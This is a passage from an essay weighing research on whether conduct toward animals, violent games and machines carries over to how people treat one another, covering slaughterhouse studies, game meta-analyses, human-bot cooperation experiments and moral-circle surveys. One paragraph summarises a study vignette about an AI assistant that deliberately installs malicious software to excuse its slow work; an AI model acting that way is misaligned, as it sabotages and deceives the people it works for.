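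Sinclair would have predicted the fall in assaults. The fall in thefts fits his theory less well, and according to the paper, the results are consistent with an economic explanation as well as one based on violence. A slaughterhouse brings traders, cash and strangers into a town, which may account for some of the crime. Even so, these results are a better reason to take carry-over seriously than anything in the American county figures.

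### What slaughterhouse workers report

Research on slaughterhouse workers themselves is more worrying but harder to interpret. Slade and Alleyne (2021), in *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment*, reviewed 14 studies and found that workers generally had more depression and anxiety than comparison groups, with some evidence of greater hostility. In an Australian study, slaughterhouse workers scored higher than farmers for physical aggression. But that study had only 26 workers, and those who loaded carcasses scored higher than those on the kill floor, which is the opposite of what we would expect if killing made people aggressive.

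Slade and Alleyne conclude that nobody yet knows whether slaughterhouse work causes these problems. People with a criminal record or poor mental health may take slaughterhouse jobs because few other employers will hire them. To find out, researchers would need to follow new workers for years alongside similar people in other jobs.

Some workers believe the job changed them. In *Slaughtering for a living*, an interview study, one man says he now loses his temper quickly and "the fists swing". Another says of a pet that annoys him at home, "I can kick it if I want to because I kill cattle every day." His remark is the clearest description in any of this research of violence at work carrying over into life at home, but it concerns an animal rather than a person. He still knows that a pet is different from a bullock, but killing cattle has made kicking a pet seem trivial to him.

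People can be wrong about why they have changed, and a man with a gruelling job has many reasons to be short-tempered. Workers in the same study also talk about guilt and shame, so the killing had not simply numbed them. Others in the research that Slade and Alleyne reviewed became withdrawn at home because they were exhausted. A father who is too tired to talk to his children fails in a positive duty, but not because he has become hard. Long hours on a car assembly line could have the same result, so this is a case of diversion.

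Together, these studies suggest that most adults can kill animals at work without becoming violent criminals, as Johnson and Verdicchio said. But the work may still change people in ways that arrest figures would miss, such as making a man rougher with his family.

### How large the effects of violent games are

Unlike the abuser and the slaughterman, someone who plays a violent game hurts nothing and knows it. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such games make people more aggressive. The American Psychological Association's 2020 *Resolution on Violent Video Games* found a small, reliable association between violent games and aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but too little evidence to say that the games cause violence. It also warned that blaming games for violent crimes draws attention away from better-established causes, such as a history of violence.

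The best evidence about long-term effects comes from studies that measure how much violent gaming young people do and then check their aggression months or years later. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 such studies with more than 17,000 participants. All of them adjusted for participants' initial aggression, since aggressive children may choose violent games. Those who did more violent gaming became slightly more physically aggressive. The coefficient was about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it fell to 0.08 after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

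Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found an effect size of 0.059. Among the studies that followed more of what they considered best practice, it was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that weak methods and researchers' expectations explain the link better than any real effect of games.

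To see what these coefficients mean in numbers of people, suppose we divide teenagers into two equal groups, those who play more violent games and those who play fewer, and then divide the same teenagers into a more aggressive half and a less aggressive half. If games made no difference, 50 of every 100 heavier players would be in the more aggressive half. The table gives the rough number for each estimate, treating the estimate as an ordinary correlation.

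| Estimate | Size | Heavier players in the more aggressive half |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship | 0 | 50 in 100 |
| Drummond and colleagues, studies with better methods | 0.012 | 50.4 in 100 |
| Drummond and colleagues, all studies | 0.059 | 51.9 in 100 |
| Prescott and colleagues, with other differences allowed for | 0.08 | 52.5 in 100 |

The two sides are therefore arguing about two or three teenagers in every hundred. An effect that small could still matter to a whole country, because so many people play, but it would be almost useless for predicting what any one player will do. Drummond and colleagues also found weaker links in studies that lasted longer. If violent play hardened people a little each time, the links in those studies should have been stronger.

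These studies mostly followed children and teenagers, whereas the separation view is about adults. Simone Kühn and colleagues (2019) tested adults in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* They assigned 77 people to play either the violent game *Grand Theft Auto V* or the peaceful game *The Sims 3* every day for two months, or to play nothing. Because the researchers chose who played what, a taste for violence could not explain any difference between the groups. They tested everyone before the two months, straight afterwards and two months later, and found no significant changes in aggression, empathy, sexist attitudes or dealings with other people.

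This is good evidence against a large effect on adults. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in the table, which would take many hundreds of players to detect. Two months is also short, since Kant expected character to harden over years.

A later experiment looked directly at pity, the feeling that Aquinas and Kant thought cruelty would weaken. In *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect on human empathy* (2023), Lengersdorff and colleagues had 89 men with little experience of violent games play either a very violent game or a nonviolent version of it over two weeks. Before and afterwards, they scanned the men's brains and asked for their reactions while someone else was in pain. The violent game did not reduce the men's empathy or dull their response to pictures of real violence.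 The researchers accept that longer play, or play by more vulnerable people, might have a different result. But if overriding pity for imaginary victims quickly weakened pity for real ones, this experiment should have found some sign of this.

### How far the findings apply to machines

A man who beats a dog believes that he is causing pain, unlike one who beats a robot. This willingness to cause pain probably explains much of the connection between animal abuse and violence toward people. Even if some of the connection is causal, figures on animal abusers would therefore exaggerate the danger from people who hit robots. Activists who quote the MSPCA's "five times" figure to support robot protection laws would be applying it to a group that may have very little in common with the people in the MSPCA's files.

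Slaughterhouse research gives the separation view better support. The workers kill animals that can feel, with their own hands, for years. If this has only a small or doubtful effect on how they treat people, it is hard to believe that rough handling of a machine would do more. The weak point in this argument, as in the comparison with boxing, is the setting. A slaughterhouse worker stops killing when his shift ends, but the daughter goes between the robot seal and her father without such a break. A bullock also doesn't look or sound like a person, while some robots can beg in English for the beating to stop.

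Attacking a robot is more like playing a violent game than like hurting an animal in one important respect, since both the player and the robot's owner know that nothing suffers. Research on games suggests that this knowledge protects people, or at least that pretend violence has very little effect on real violence. But a player only presses buttons, while someone who hits a robot practises the blow itself, and that might have an effect that research on games would not show. On the other hand, robots are expensive and break, so few people will attack one as often as a keen player shoots at imaginary enemies.

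All this suggests that abusing robots probably has little effect on serious violence, though games are too different from robots for the figure of two or three in a hundred to carry over. The research is less reassuring about minor unkindness, because the American Psychological Association did find an association between violent games and yelling and pushing. Those are much closer than murder to what might go wrong between a tired carer and an old man.

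The evidence gives even less guidance about positive duties. Someone who never hits or shouts at anybody may still leave her father waiting an hour for a drink, and that would not show up in arrest records or tests of aggression. Cruelty and neglect differed in the animal cases, so we shouldn't assume that findings about one apply to the other.

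## Whether conduct toward machines changes conduct toward people

Research on violent games and slaughterhouses provides only indirect evidence about machines. Flattery knew of no direct evidence in 2023, but several teams have since had people interact with a machine, or watch or read about one, and then recorded how these participants treated or judged a person. The experiments mostly concern cooperation and courtesy, and none asked anyone to be cruel to a machine, so they test something milder than what Kant feared.

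### Playing with a bot, then with a person

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two online experiments in which 4,171 American adults made 83,411 decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or act selfishly. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but a player earns the most by acting selfishly while the other cooperates, and the least by cooperating alone. One randomly chosen round decided each player's bonus of up to four dollars. Because cooperating means giving up some money so that someone else gets more, the game has more to do with duties to help than with duties not to harm.

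Participants first played ten rounds with a partner. Harrell and Traeger told some of them that the partner was a bot and others that it was a human, but a simple program made the choices in both cases. It followed one of four strategies: always cooperating, always acting selfishly, choosing at random, or playing tit for tat (cooperating at first and then copying the participant's previous choice). Everyone then played ten more rounds with a new partner who, with a few exceptions, really was another participant.

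People cooperated less in the first ten rounds if they thought their partner was a bot, and they were more willing to exploit a bot that always cooperated than a supposed human who did. Neither result shows that they confused duties to people with duties to machines. A bot has no use for money, and Harrell and Traeger did not say where its winnings would go, so a player who exploited it wronged nobody.

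But people who had played with a bot also cooperated less with the new partner, who *could* use the money. The odds ratios in the table compare the odds of cooperating with the new partner after different kinds of first partner. A ratio below 1 means less cooperation, and one above 1 means more.

| First partner | First experiment (2,053 people) | Second experiment (2,118 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Bot rather than human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
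| Tit for tat rather than random choices | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Always cooperative rather than random choices | 1.86 | 1.60 |

Suppose a woman would cooperate in 60 of 100 rounds after playing with a human. After playing with a bot, she would cooperate in about 42 if the first experiment's estimate is right, or about 53 if the second's is.

The second estimate is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people whose first partners had been the same kind, so two players who had both met a selfish bot could make each other play more selfishly. People who had played with a bot were also more likely to suspect that their human partner was a bot too. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people regardless of their first partners, and this difference in suspicion disappeared.

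The first partner's behaviour mattered about as much when people thought it was a bot as when they thought it was human. If we combine the two effects in the second experiment, the initial odds of cooperating with a stranger were about 1.4 times as high for people who had played with a tit-for-tat bot as for people who had played with a supposed human choosing at random. The benefit of a tit-for-tat partner disappeared by about the fifth round. A selfish first partner made no difference at first, but by the fourth round people who had played with one were cooperating less than those whose partner had chosen at random, and their cooperation did not recover.

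Harrell and Traeger conclude that dealing with bots reduces cooperation between people. But everyone in their experiments played with a bot or a human first, so the result could also mean that playing with a human makes people more cooperative with the next one. If machines reduce cooperation, an hour with the seal might leave the daughter less generous than an hour alone. If human company increases it, the seal does no harm unless it replaces an hour with another person, which would be diversion.

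In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger asked participants before the first round how much empathy they felt for their first partner. People who expected a bot reported less empathy, and those who reported less empathy cooperated less with the human later. Adjusting for empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so reduced empathy may explain part of the effect. But warm people may report more empathy for any partner and cooperate more with everyone. Harrell and Traeger acknowledge that they did not measure participants' general empathy beforehand.

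This effect differs somewhat from the hardening Kant described, which comes from a person's own conduct. Harrell and Traeger adjusted their results for how much each participant had cooperated in the first ten rounds, so practice at being selfish does not explain the remaining effect of playing with a bot. They also randomly assigned the machine's behaviour, whereas a test of Kant's claim would randomly assign the person's. Sessions lasted only 10 to 13 minutes on average, and the bot was shown as a picture of a robot and could not speak.

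Harrell and Traeger describe related experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which an algorithm divided money unfairly. People who had dealt with it were less willing to punish an unfair human in a later task. Standing up for someone who has received less than their share is close to a positive duty, so the machine may have made people less helpful. But Zhang and colleagues did not include a fair algorithm, so people may have been reacting either to the unfairness or to dealing with a machine at all.

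### Judging someone's work after using a chatbot

Judging another person's efforts is closer to daily life than playing a game with bonuses. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,261 adults. Each participant worked with a partner for two and a half minutes to think up a funny caption for a photograph. The partner was always GPT-4, a language model, but the researchers told some people that it was another participant called Alex. Everyone then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by someone called Taylor, from 1 to 10.

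People who knew they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower marks. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who knew they had worked with an AI would give the lower mark roughly 57 times in 100.

In the second experiment, participants rated the caption twice, once for Taylor to see and once for the researchers alone. The AI group gave lower marks both times, so they seem to have thought less of the work itself and were not just less concerned to spare Taylor's feelings.

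Tey and colleagues think that people carried a demanding attitude over from the AI to Taylor. In the conversations, people were more demanding with the AI than with "Alex" and treated it more as a tool, though they were about equally polite to both. Alternatively, people may expect an AI to be clever and then hold the next caption to a higher standard. A separate group of 946 people found captions from the two conditions equally funny, which rules out a difference in quality but not in what participants expected. As in the game with bots, nobody worked alone first, so a few friendly minutes with "Alex" may have made people more generous than usual.

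Taylor was fictional, so the low marks harmed nobody. A teacher who used a chatbot before marking essays could do more harm, but only if the effect lasted for more than an essay or two. Tey and colleagues measured the effect immediately after the conversation, and they suggest a "cool down" period might help.

### When a machine seems to have feelings

A machine might also change how people see one another even if they do nothing to it. Kim and McGill propose that humanlike machines lower people's view of other humans. They call this effect assimilation-induced dehumanization and expect it mainly from machines that seem to have feelings.

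Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, says this happens when people interact with emotionally intelligent machines. But the adults in the five main experiments of *AI induced dehumanization* only watched a short video or read a description before answering questions about people. The table gives the results of four of these experiments.

| People | Machine that seems emotional | Comparison | Result (emotional machine first) |
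|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | A two-legged robot dancing | The same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions, from 1 to 7: 3.04 against 2.64 |
| 651 | A therapy program that responds to subtle emotions | A medical diagnosis program | Seeing people as less human, from 1 to 7: 3.12 against 2.92 |
| 280 | AI that an article calls emotionally perceptive | AI that an article calls emotionally limited | Chose an Amazon gift card: 65% against 52% |
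| 331 | A customer service assistant that adapts to moods | An assistant that writes summaries | Donated their bonus: 37% against 50% |

The harsh conditions included replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing the workers in tiny capsules. Supporting such conditions comes closest to breaching a negative duty, although the workers were imaginary. In the gift card experiment, people read about conditions in Amazon's warehouses and then chose between Amazon and Costco for a card they could win in a draw. The last experiment bears on a positive duty, but people had only a 25-cent bonus to give to a fund for the mental health of the company's human staff.

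In the experiment with the therapy program, a third group read about software that only analysed survey answers. This group scored 2.86, and the group that read about the diagnosis program did not score significantly higher. A program's apparent ability to feel therefore affected the scores, while its apparent ability to think had no significant effect.

In another experiment, with 451 people, Kim and McGill reversed the effect by telling some viewers that the robot could also see infrared light and X-rays. Among these viewers, those who watched it dance saw people as more human than those who watched it do parkour did. Such a robot is so unlike a person that it may remind viewers how different people are from robots.

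Two features of the gift card experiment make it less convincing. The article about AI's limits said that machines lack "intrinsic human empathy", which may have raised readers' opinion of people. Kim and McGill also had participants place both AI and an average person on a single line from a mindless object to a mature human. Kim told Dolan that the trouble starts when people unconsciously judge humans and AI by the same standard of humanness, but participants had to use the same standard to place both on the line. A supplementary experiment used ordinary questions about people instead of the line and found a similar pattern. The experiment with the therapy program avoided both problems, and its effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

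This route is different from habit, because these participants saw or read about a machine only once and did nothing to it. Someone could always be gentle with a robot and still think less of people because of the robot. The route also doesn't require believing that machines feel. Even those who watched the robot dance rated its capacity for feeling at only 1.76 out of 7, compared with 1.45 among those who watched the parkour. Supporters of the separation view usually expect a correct belief about machines to protect people, but here it may not have been enough.

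The remedies differ too. If cruelty to machines hardens people, they should treat machines more kindly. But kindness to machines would not stop other people from seeming less human, and it might make this worse if it encouraged owners to see feelings in their machines. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) recommends that companies stress what makes AI unlike humans and remind customers when they are dealing with a real person. Flattery's principle that designers should make machines seem less like feeling beings would guard against both dangers.

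### Whether seeing a mind in a machine makes habits carry over

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, also think it matters whether people see a mind in a machine, but for a different reason. They argue that people who see an AI as conscious use the same mental schemas (learned expectations about minds) with it as with each other, so the way they treat the AI carries over to people. They suggest that society consider moral protection for AI whether or not it is conscious, for much the same reason that Kant gave for looking after the old dog.

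Their paper proposes a theory and reviews other people's research. They call the findings about later dealings with people "limited and sometimes indirect", but conclude that conduct toward machines does affect those dealings. Some of their examples support only a weaker claim. For instance, users of Replika, a companion chatbot, came to write more like their chatbot over time. This shows that the chatbot influenced how they wrote, but not that they wrote differently to their friends.

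Guingrich and Graziano also describe a study in which Banks compared what 469 people said about a machine's mind with how they explained its behaviour. People tended to explain the behaviour of humanlike AI in terms of beliefs and intentions, but this was unrelated to whether they said it had a mind. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, asking the daughter whether the seal has a mind would therefore not reveal whether her habits with it could carry over to people. Sweeney could reply that readers explain the behaviour of characters in novels in the same way without treating their families differently as a result.

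These theories lead to conflicting predictions about a robot that talked kindly to the father and seemed to care about him. Suppose the daughter is always polite to it. Guingrich and Graziano would expect her politeness to carry over to people. Kim and McGill would expect her to see people as slightly less human, because the robot seems to have feelings. Harrell and Traeger suggest that a more humanlike robot might evoke more empathy than their bot did, and so make her more cooperative afterwards. To decide between these predictions, researchers would have to vary both how much the robot seems to feel and how participants treat it, then observe how the participants treat another person.

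### Learning from what other people and machines do

People can also pick up conduct by watching others. Taeshik Gong (2025) studied how customers react when they see another customer mistreat a service robot. According to van der Hoeven, in *When Robots Are Mistreated*, some people who watched simulated scenes on video took the rudeness as normal and were inclined to copy it, while others felt empathy for the robot and wanted to treat it better. Copying was more likely if the robot looked less human, and empathy was more likely if it had features such as expressive eyes. The reaction also depended on the observer's moral identity, meaning how much being a moral person was part of their sense of self.

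This research is about rudeness, so it concerns a negative duty, but the rudeness was toward robots. Gong suggests that such behaviour may extend to human employees. If it does, the daughter would be at risk even if she only watched her brother throw the seal into a cupboard, because she could learn from him.

Some research on "spillover" measures how one individual's conduct affects opinions of its whole group, not how people treat each other. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), American adults read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. When the assistant was an AI, readers thought worse of AIs in general and considered them less deserving of moral concern. In the second of the two experiments, with 684 people, a human assistant who did the same thing did not lower readers' opinion of humans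 in general.

Manoli and colleagues measured how blame passes from one AI to all AIs, and they asked about attitudes, not conduct. They suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are, because AIs are outsiders. This is compatible with the separation view, since someone who lumps all machines together may still keep them apart from people. But if some machines ever deserved concern, lumping them together could be unfair to them, because one chatbot's bad behaviour would count against the rest.

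### What children carry over from a talking machine

Many parents worry that children who give orders to voice assistants will start ordering people about. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a way of speaking can carry over at all by teaching children an invented one. In the study, 22 children aged five to ten talked to an animated character on a tablet, which a hidden researcher controlled. The character sometimes slowed its speech drastically, and it taught the children to say "bungo" to speed it up. The children then talked to a second character, a parent and a researcher they had not met, all of whom also slowed down at some point.

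Without prompting, 17 of the 22 children used the word with the second character and 15 with their parent, but only 4 with the researcher. Twelve kept using it with their parent at home. Most of them said it warmly and playfully with their parents, which they had not done with the character, and some families came to treat it as a private joke.

Most of the children carried the word over to a parent, although the study is sometimes read as evidence that nothing carries over. They also adapted the word to the person, and few of them tried it on a stranger. This gives some support to the separation view, and it comes from children, whom the view's supporters usually leave out.

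The study provides less evidence about rudeness. "Bungo" was a new and harmless word, and the parents had agreed to take part, so children had no reason to avoid saying it to them. The lab session lasted about 46 minutes, whereas a child may give orders to a voice assistant for years. Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that talking to such a machine might still subtly affect children's choice of words or their tone with other people.

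Guingrich and Graziano describe a longer study that suggests the opposite. It followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks, and its researchers concluded that the aggressive tone in which children shouted commands often carried over into how they talked to family and friends. One parent said their son shouted when they did not listen, because he thought they would respond to that tone as the machine did. This looks like a habit spreading in daily life, but it is hard to be sure without similar families who had no assistant, because children shouted at inattentive parents before voice assistants existed.

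Both studies concern courtesy, and neither tested whether children became less willing to help. A boy who shouts for his dinner may still help his sister when she falls over.

### Five days with a robot

Most of the experiments with adults lasted only minutes, but in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot* (2019), Cross, Riddoch and colleagues gave 26 students in Wales a small toy robot called Cozmo to take home for five days. Cozmo recognises faces, plays games and acts frustrated when it loses. The students spent a little over three hours with it on average, though six fell short of the researchers' two-hour minimum.

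Before and after the five days, the students lay in a brain scanner and watched videos in which Cozmo and a woman appeared to receive painful or pleasant electric shocks. Cross and colleagues expected that living with Cozmo would make the students' response to its pain more like their response to the woman's. Brain activity tends to weaken when a person sees the same kind of thing twice, so if the students had come to respond to robot and human pain alike, seeing one after the other should have weakened the activity more than before, but it did not. The students also felt no closer to Cozmo and still rated its expressions as less intense than the woman's.

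The experiment measured only the students' feelings, mainly toward the robot, so it cannot show whether they treated anyone differently. It counts against the idea that familiarity quickly breaks down the distinction between a machine and a person. However, it had no comparison group that spent the week without a robot, and with 26 students it could have missed a modest change.

The Cozmo experiment also gives little support to the hope that robots will make their owners kinder. Three hours of play did not noticeably increase the students' empathy for Cozmo, so it would be surprising if it increased their empathy for other people. But Cozmo was a toy they could put away when they were bored. None of them had to get up for it at night, or go straight from its cries to a parent who needed help. A longer experiment with carers would be a better test of what happens to the daughter.

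## Whether care for one kind of being reduces care for another

The students who took the robot Cozmo home felt no closer to it after five days, so the experiment could not test whether growing fond of a machine reduces care for people. Supporters of the diversion view think it does. Midgley thought compassion grows with use, so she would expect people to get at least as much care as before. Psychologists have tested parts of this disagreement, mostly by studying people's care for animals, and nearly all of their research is about duties to help.

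### A koala or a person

In experiments published in 2022, Daryl Cameron and colleagues let people choose when to empathise with humans and with koalas. The researchers picked koalas because few people think of them as pets or food. Faunalytics' *Empathy For Animals Does Not Have To Be Zero-Sum* describes two tasks, both using pictures of a person or a koala. In the "Feel" task, participants tried to share the emotions of the person or koala and wrote three words describing those emotions. In the "Describe" task, they wrote three words about its appearance.

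About 200 people did a Feel task and a Describe task 20 times each, choosing each time between a picture of a human and a picture of a koala. They chose the koala in only 33 per cent of the Feel rounds. New participants then saw one picture at a time, 18 of humans and 18 of koalas, and chose only which task to do. They chose Feel about 50 per cent of the time for koalas and about 42 per cent for humans.

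Participants chose koalas in 33 per cent of the rounds that asked for empathy and 28 per cent of those that asked only for a description. They may therefore have avoided koalas because they found human faces easier or more interesting, rather than because they save their empathy for their own species. When choosing a koala no longer meant turning down a human, people were about as willing to share its feelings as to describe it. The experimenters set the limit of one picture per round, so it is not evidence of how much empathy the participants had. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the project, Cameron and colleagues concluded that removing the "zero-sum presentation", in which one side can gain only if the other loses, made empathy for animals seem easier.

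These results do not show that empathy is unlimited. Participants found empathising more demanding than describing, especially with humans, and they declined to share a person's feelings more than half the time. The percentages also do not show whether empathising with koalas makes people less ready to empathise with humans. Researchers could test this by having one group empathise with a long series of koalas while another group describes them, then comparing how ready each group is to empathise with a human.

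The even split may also be specific to koalas. *The Effects of Stereotypes About Animals’ Competence and Warmth on Empathy Choice* reports two studies, with 173 and 202 people, that used 48 animals from 16 species. Participants chose an empathic perspective less often than an objective one for every group of animals, though they empathised more often with animals seen as competent.

Nobody in Cameron's experiments had to help anyone. In the second design, half of the people expected to be asked how much money they would be willing to donate, but this did not significantly change their choices. Writing three words about a koala's feelings takes far less time and effort than spending an afternoon at the vet's, so the results bear on Midgley's claim about compassion but have little bearing on how the daughter spends her Sundays.

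### Caring about more kinds of being

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) measured how widely people's concern extends. Its Moral Expansiveness Scale lists 30 beings and things in ten groups of three, such as family and friends, stigmatised people, animals and plants. Participants place each one in one of four rings. The inner circle, for those whose welfare they feel obliged to ensure, scores 3 points, the outer circle 2, the fringes of concern 1, and anything outside 0. Totals can range from 0 to 90, and 117 Americans in the first study averaged 44. Participants can put any number of entries in each ring, so they don't have to move a person outward to make room for an animal.

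If people had only a limited amount of concern, those who cared more about animals should have cared less about other people. The table shows how concern for each group of people correlated with concern for animals in that first study. A negative correlation would mean that people who cared more about animals tended to care less about that group.

| Concern for | With concern for more sentient animals | With concern for less sentient animals |
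|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| The participant's own group | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Revered people | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Outsiders | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Stigmatised people | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Villains | 0.03 | 0.08 |

None of the correlations is negative, and the highest is for people whom others tend to look down on. Some of the correlation may arise because some people give everyone high ratings on questionnaires. The correlations also describe averages across people, and Kirkland (2022) cites research in which some people ascribed more moral worth to human outsiders and others to animals and ecosystems.

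The scale is a poor test of what happens within a family. Family and friends scored 8.9 out of 9, with hardly any variation, so concern for animals could make almost no difference to their scores. The daughter would put her father in the inner circle even if she had not visited him for a month.

Crimston and colleagues also asked people what they would do for others. In one study, people with higher totals said they were more willing to donate a kidney to someone outside their family. In another, 289 people imagined a dictator who would spare a threatened group if one volunteer died in its place. People with higher totals said they were more willing to die for each of the four human groups, including prisoners and people from their home town.

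This may not support Midgley's view, because 18 of the 30 items on the scale are human, and people with high totals may be ready to help people simply because they care about people. A better test is whether concern for *non-humans* goes with helping people. The study about the dictator included a measure close to this, a questionnaire about how connected participants felt to nature. Those who felt more connected were somewhat more willing to die for chimpanzees and coral reefs, but neither more nor less willing to die for any of the human groups (correlations between −0.04 and −0.01). We would expect clearly negative correlations on the diversion view and positive ones on Midgley's. However, feeling connected to nature is not the same as looking after an animal for years, and people may overstate their willingness to die when the dictator is imaginary.

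Some questions set animals against people. Participants had to say, for instance, whether it mattered more to protect the habitats of great apes or to keep the cost of living stable in America. On these questions, people with higher totals, and so wider concern, did lean toward animals and the environment (a correlation of 0.44). A policy that followed their answers would take something from Americans, so the diversion view is right about cases of real conflict. That would not necessarily be wrong, since even someone who puts people's most serious needs first might accept slightly higher prices to save a species.

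Only the last of the six studies measured behavior. After finishing a survey, 89 Australian students could stay behind to write in support of legal rights for a captive chimpanzee called Tommy, for no extra credit. Those with higher totals were more likely to do so, although the researchers had warned them that the campaign might disrupt farming. The students gave their time to an animal, so the study does not show whether people with wide concern do more for humans.

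In *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), a review for the Sentience Institute, Manoli and Pauketat point out that what people say they would do is a weak guide here. They cite a meta-analysis of research on environmental habits, which found that doing one green thing made people intend to do others but did not necessarily lead them to do so. Someone who has started taking shorter showers may intend to save electricity and still leave the lights on.

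### How a fixed budget produces a trade-off

A task in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) seems at first to give the opposite result. In it, 131 Americans divided 100 "moral units" among 16 circles, running from immediate family through all mammals to "all things in existence". The instructions described the units as a currency that people spend on being helpful, charitable and empathic. Conservatives gave a larger share to humans than liberals did, and liberals came closer to an even split between humans and everything else.

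With a total of 100, every unit that goes to an animal is a unit that no human gets. Suppose the daughter and her brother care equally about people, and we could measure this as 80 on some scale. He cares little about animals, at 20, while she cares about them as much as she does about people. If each then divides 100 points in proportion to what they feel, the result looks like this:

| | Concern for people | Concern for animals | Points for people | Points for animals |
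|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Daughter | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |

When a man and a woman each divide 100 points among the kinds of beings they care about, she may give people 30 points fewer than he does, even though she cares about them just as much. The whole difference comes from the rule that the points must add up to 100, but a researcher who saw only the points might conclude that her love of animals had reduced her concern for people by more than a third.

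Waytz and colleagues acknowledged that the limit was artificial and repeated the task with 263 people who could give as many units as they liked. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans, though the link was weaker. But a share has the same problem as a fixed total. The daughter's share for people would be 50 per cent and her brother's 80 per cent, even if both had reported exactly what they felt.

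The researchers therefore also looked at the raw amounts. Liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly in how many units they gave to humans, to non-humans or overall. These totals are hard to trust because they ranged from 10 to a number with 54 digits. Leaving out the most extreme participant did not change the result, but when answers vary that much, a few people can still outweigh everyone else.

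Part of this research later became a political meme. In one exercise, participants clicked on the ring that best represented the extent of their moral circle, and the researchers turned the clicks into separate heatmaps for liberals and conservatives. A click on an outer ring showed how far someone's concern reached, not whom they cared about most. But commentators used the maps to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families, as Dolan (2026) recounts in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong*.

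Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues, including Liane Young, who also worked on the 2019 paper, tested that claim in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026). They asked 899 people to rate their concern for different beings freely and also to divide 100 points among them. In the free ratings, people who cared more about distant beings did not care less about those close to them. When they divided points, trade-offs appeared, and liberals gave slightly less to family and friends because they gave more to plants and future generations. Every political group still put family and friends first in both tasks. Since the same people did both tasks, the trade-off must have come from having to divide a fixed number of points.

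Law and colleagues treat the fixed points as a stand-in for time, money and attention, which are limited. This is a fair defence, because the daughter has only so many hours on Sunday. But neither their categories nor the 16 circles included oneself, so participants could not give points to an animal by taking them from themselves. A real person can give up an evening's television to take the dog to the vet. Leaving out that option builds in the assumption that care for an animal would otherwise have gone to a person.

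### Whether empathy with animals and with people go together

For *Empathy with Animals and with Humans*, Paul mailed 514 adults two questionnaires, one on empathy with animals and one on empathy with people. People who scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other, but the correlation was modest, with a Kendall's tau of 0.26. If we picked two of these adults at random, the one with more empathy for animals would also have more empathy for people about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

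The questionnaire may explain part of the gap between the two. In *Understanding Animal Minds and Mirroring Their Emotions*, Piazza, Leach and colleagues (2026) point out that Paul's animal scale mixes empathy with other things, such as irritation at people who kiss their pets in public. Half of its 22 items mention pets, dogs or cats. The team wrote a new scale that covers many more species and separates understanding what an animal feels from feeling it oneself. In British samples of 150 and 301 people, those with more empathy for animals again tended to have more empathy for humans.

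The distinction between sharing an animal's feelings and working out what they are matters for care, because someone can be moved by a dog's whimper without knowing what is wrong. Piazza and colleagues found that people who were better at attributing feelings to animals believed they had obligations to a wider range of animals, while people who shared animals' feelings were more likely to avoid meats such as chicken. Neither finding is about helping people.

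These correlations are compatible with diversion, although they are often read as evidence against it. People who spend more on cars also tend to spend more on houses, because they are richer, but a man who buys an expensive car still has less left for his house. Similarly, a warm-hearted woman may give both her dog and her father more time than most people do, even if every hour she spends on the dog leaves her one less for her father. To detect this, we would have to compare how much time she gave her father before and after she got the dog, rather than compare her with other people.

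The correlations do not establish Midgley's claim about growth either. Some people may be tender toward both animals and humans from early childhood, for reasons unrelated to practice. The correlations do count against the stereotype of the animal lover who dislikes people. Such people exist, but if they were typical, the correlation would be negative.

### Pets and machines in place of people

Pet owners do not seem to be less empathetic than other people. Wice, Goyal and colleagues (2020) mention a 1983 study in which college students with pets reported more empathy than those without. They also note an exception, a survey of 137 children in which Daly and Morton found no difference in empathy between those with and without pets.

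Nobody assigned the pets at random, so these studies cannot show how a pet affects its owner. Empathic people may be more likely to want an animal. A man with three cats and no visitors may have stopped seeing his friends because of the cats, which would be diversion, or he may have got the cats because his friends had died.

The complaint that couples keep pets instead of having children faces the same difficulty. A country's birth rate could fall while its number of dogs rose because higher rents left young couples able to afford homes with room for a dog but not for children. Some couples may also get a dog as practice for a baby, or because they have learned that they cannot have one. To find out whether dogs replace children, researchers would need a change that made dogs easier to keep and affected nothing else, such as a law that stopped landlords in one region from refusing them,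 and would then have to count births over the following years. Even if dogs did replace some children, this would be an odd case of diversion, because a child who is never conceived is not deprived of anything, unlike the father whose daughter does not visit.

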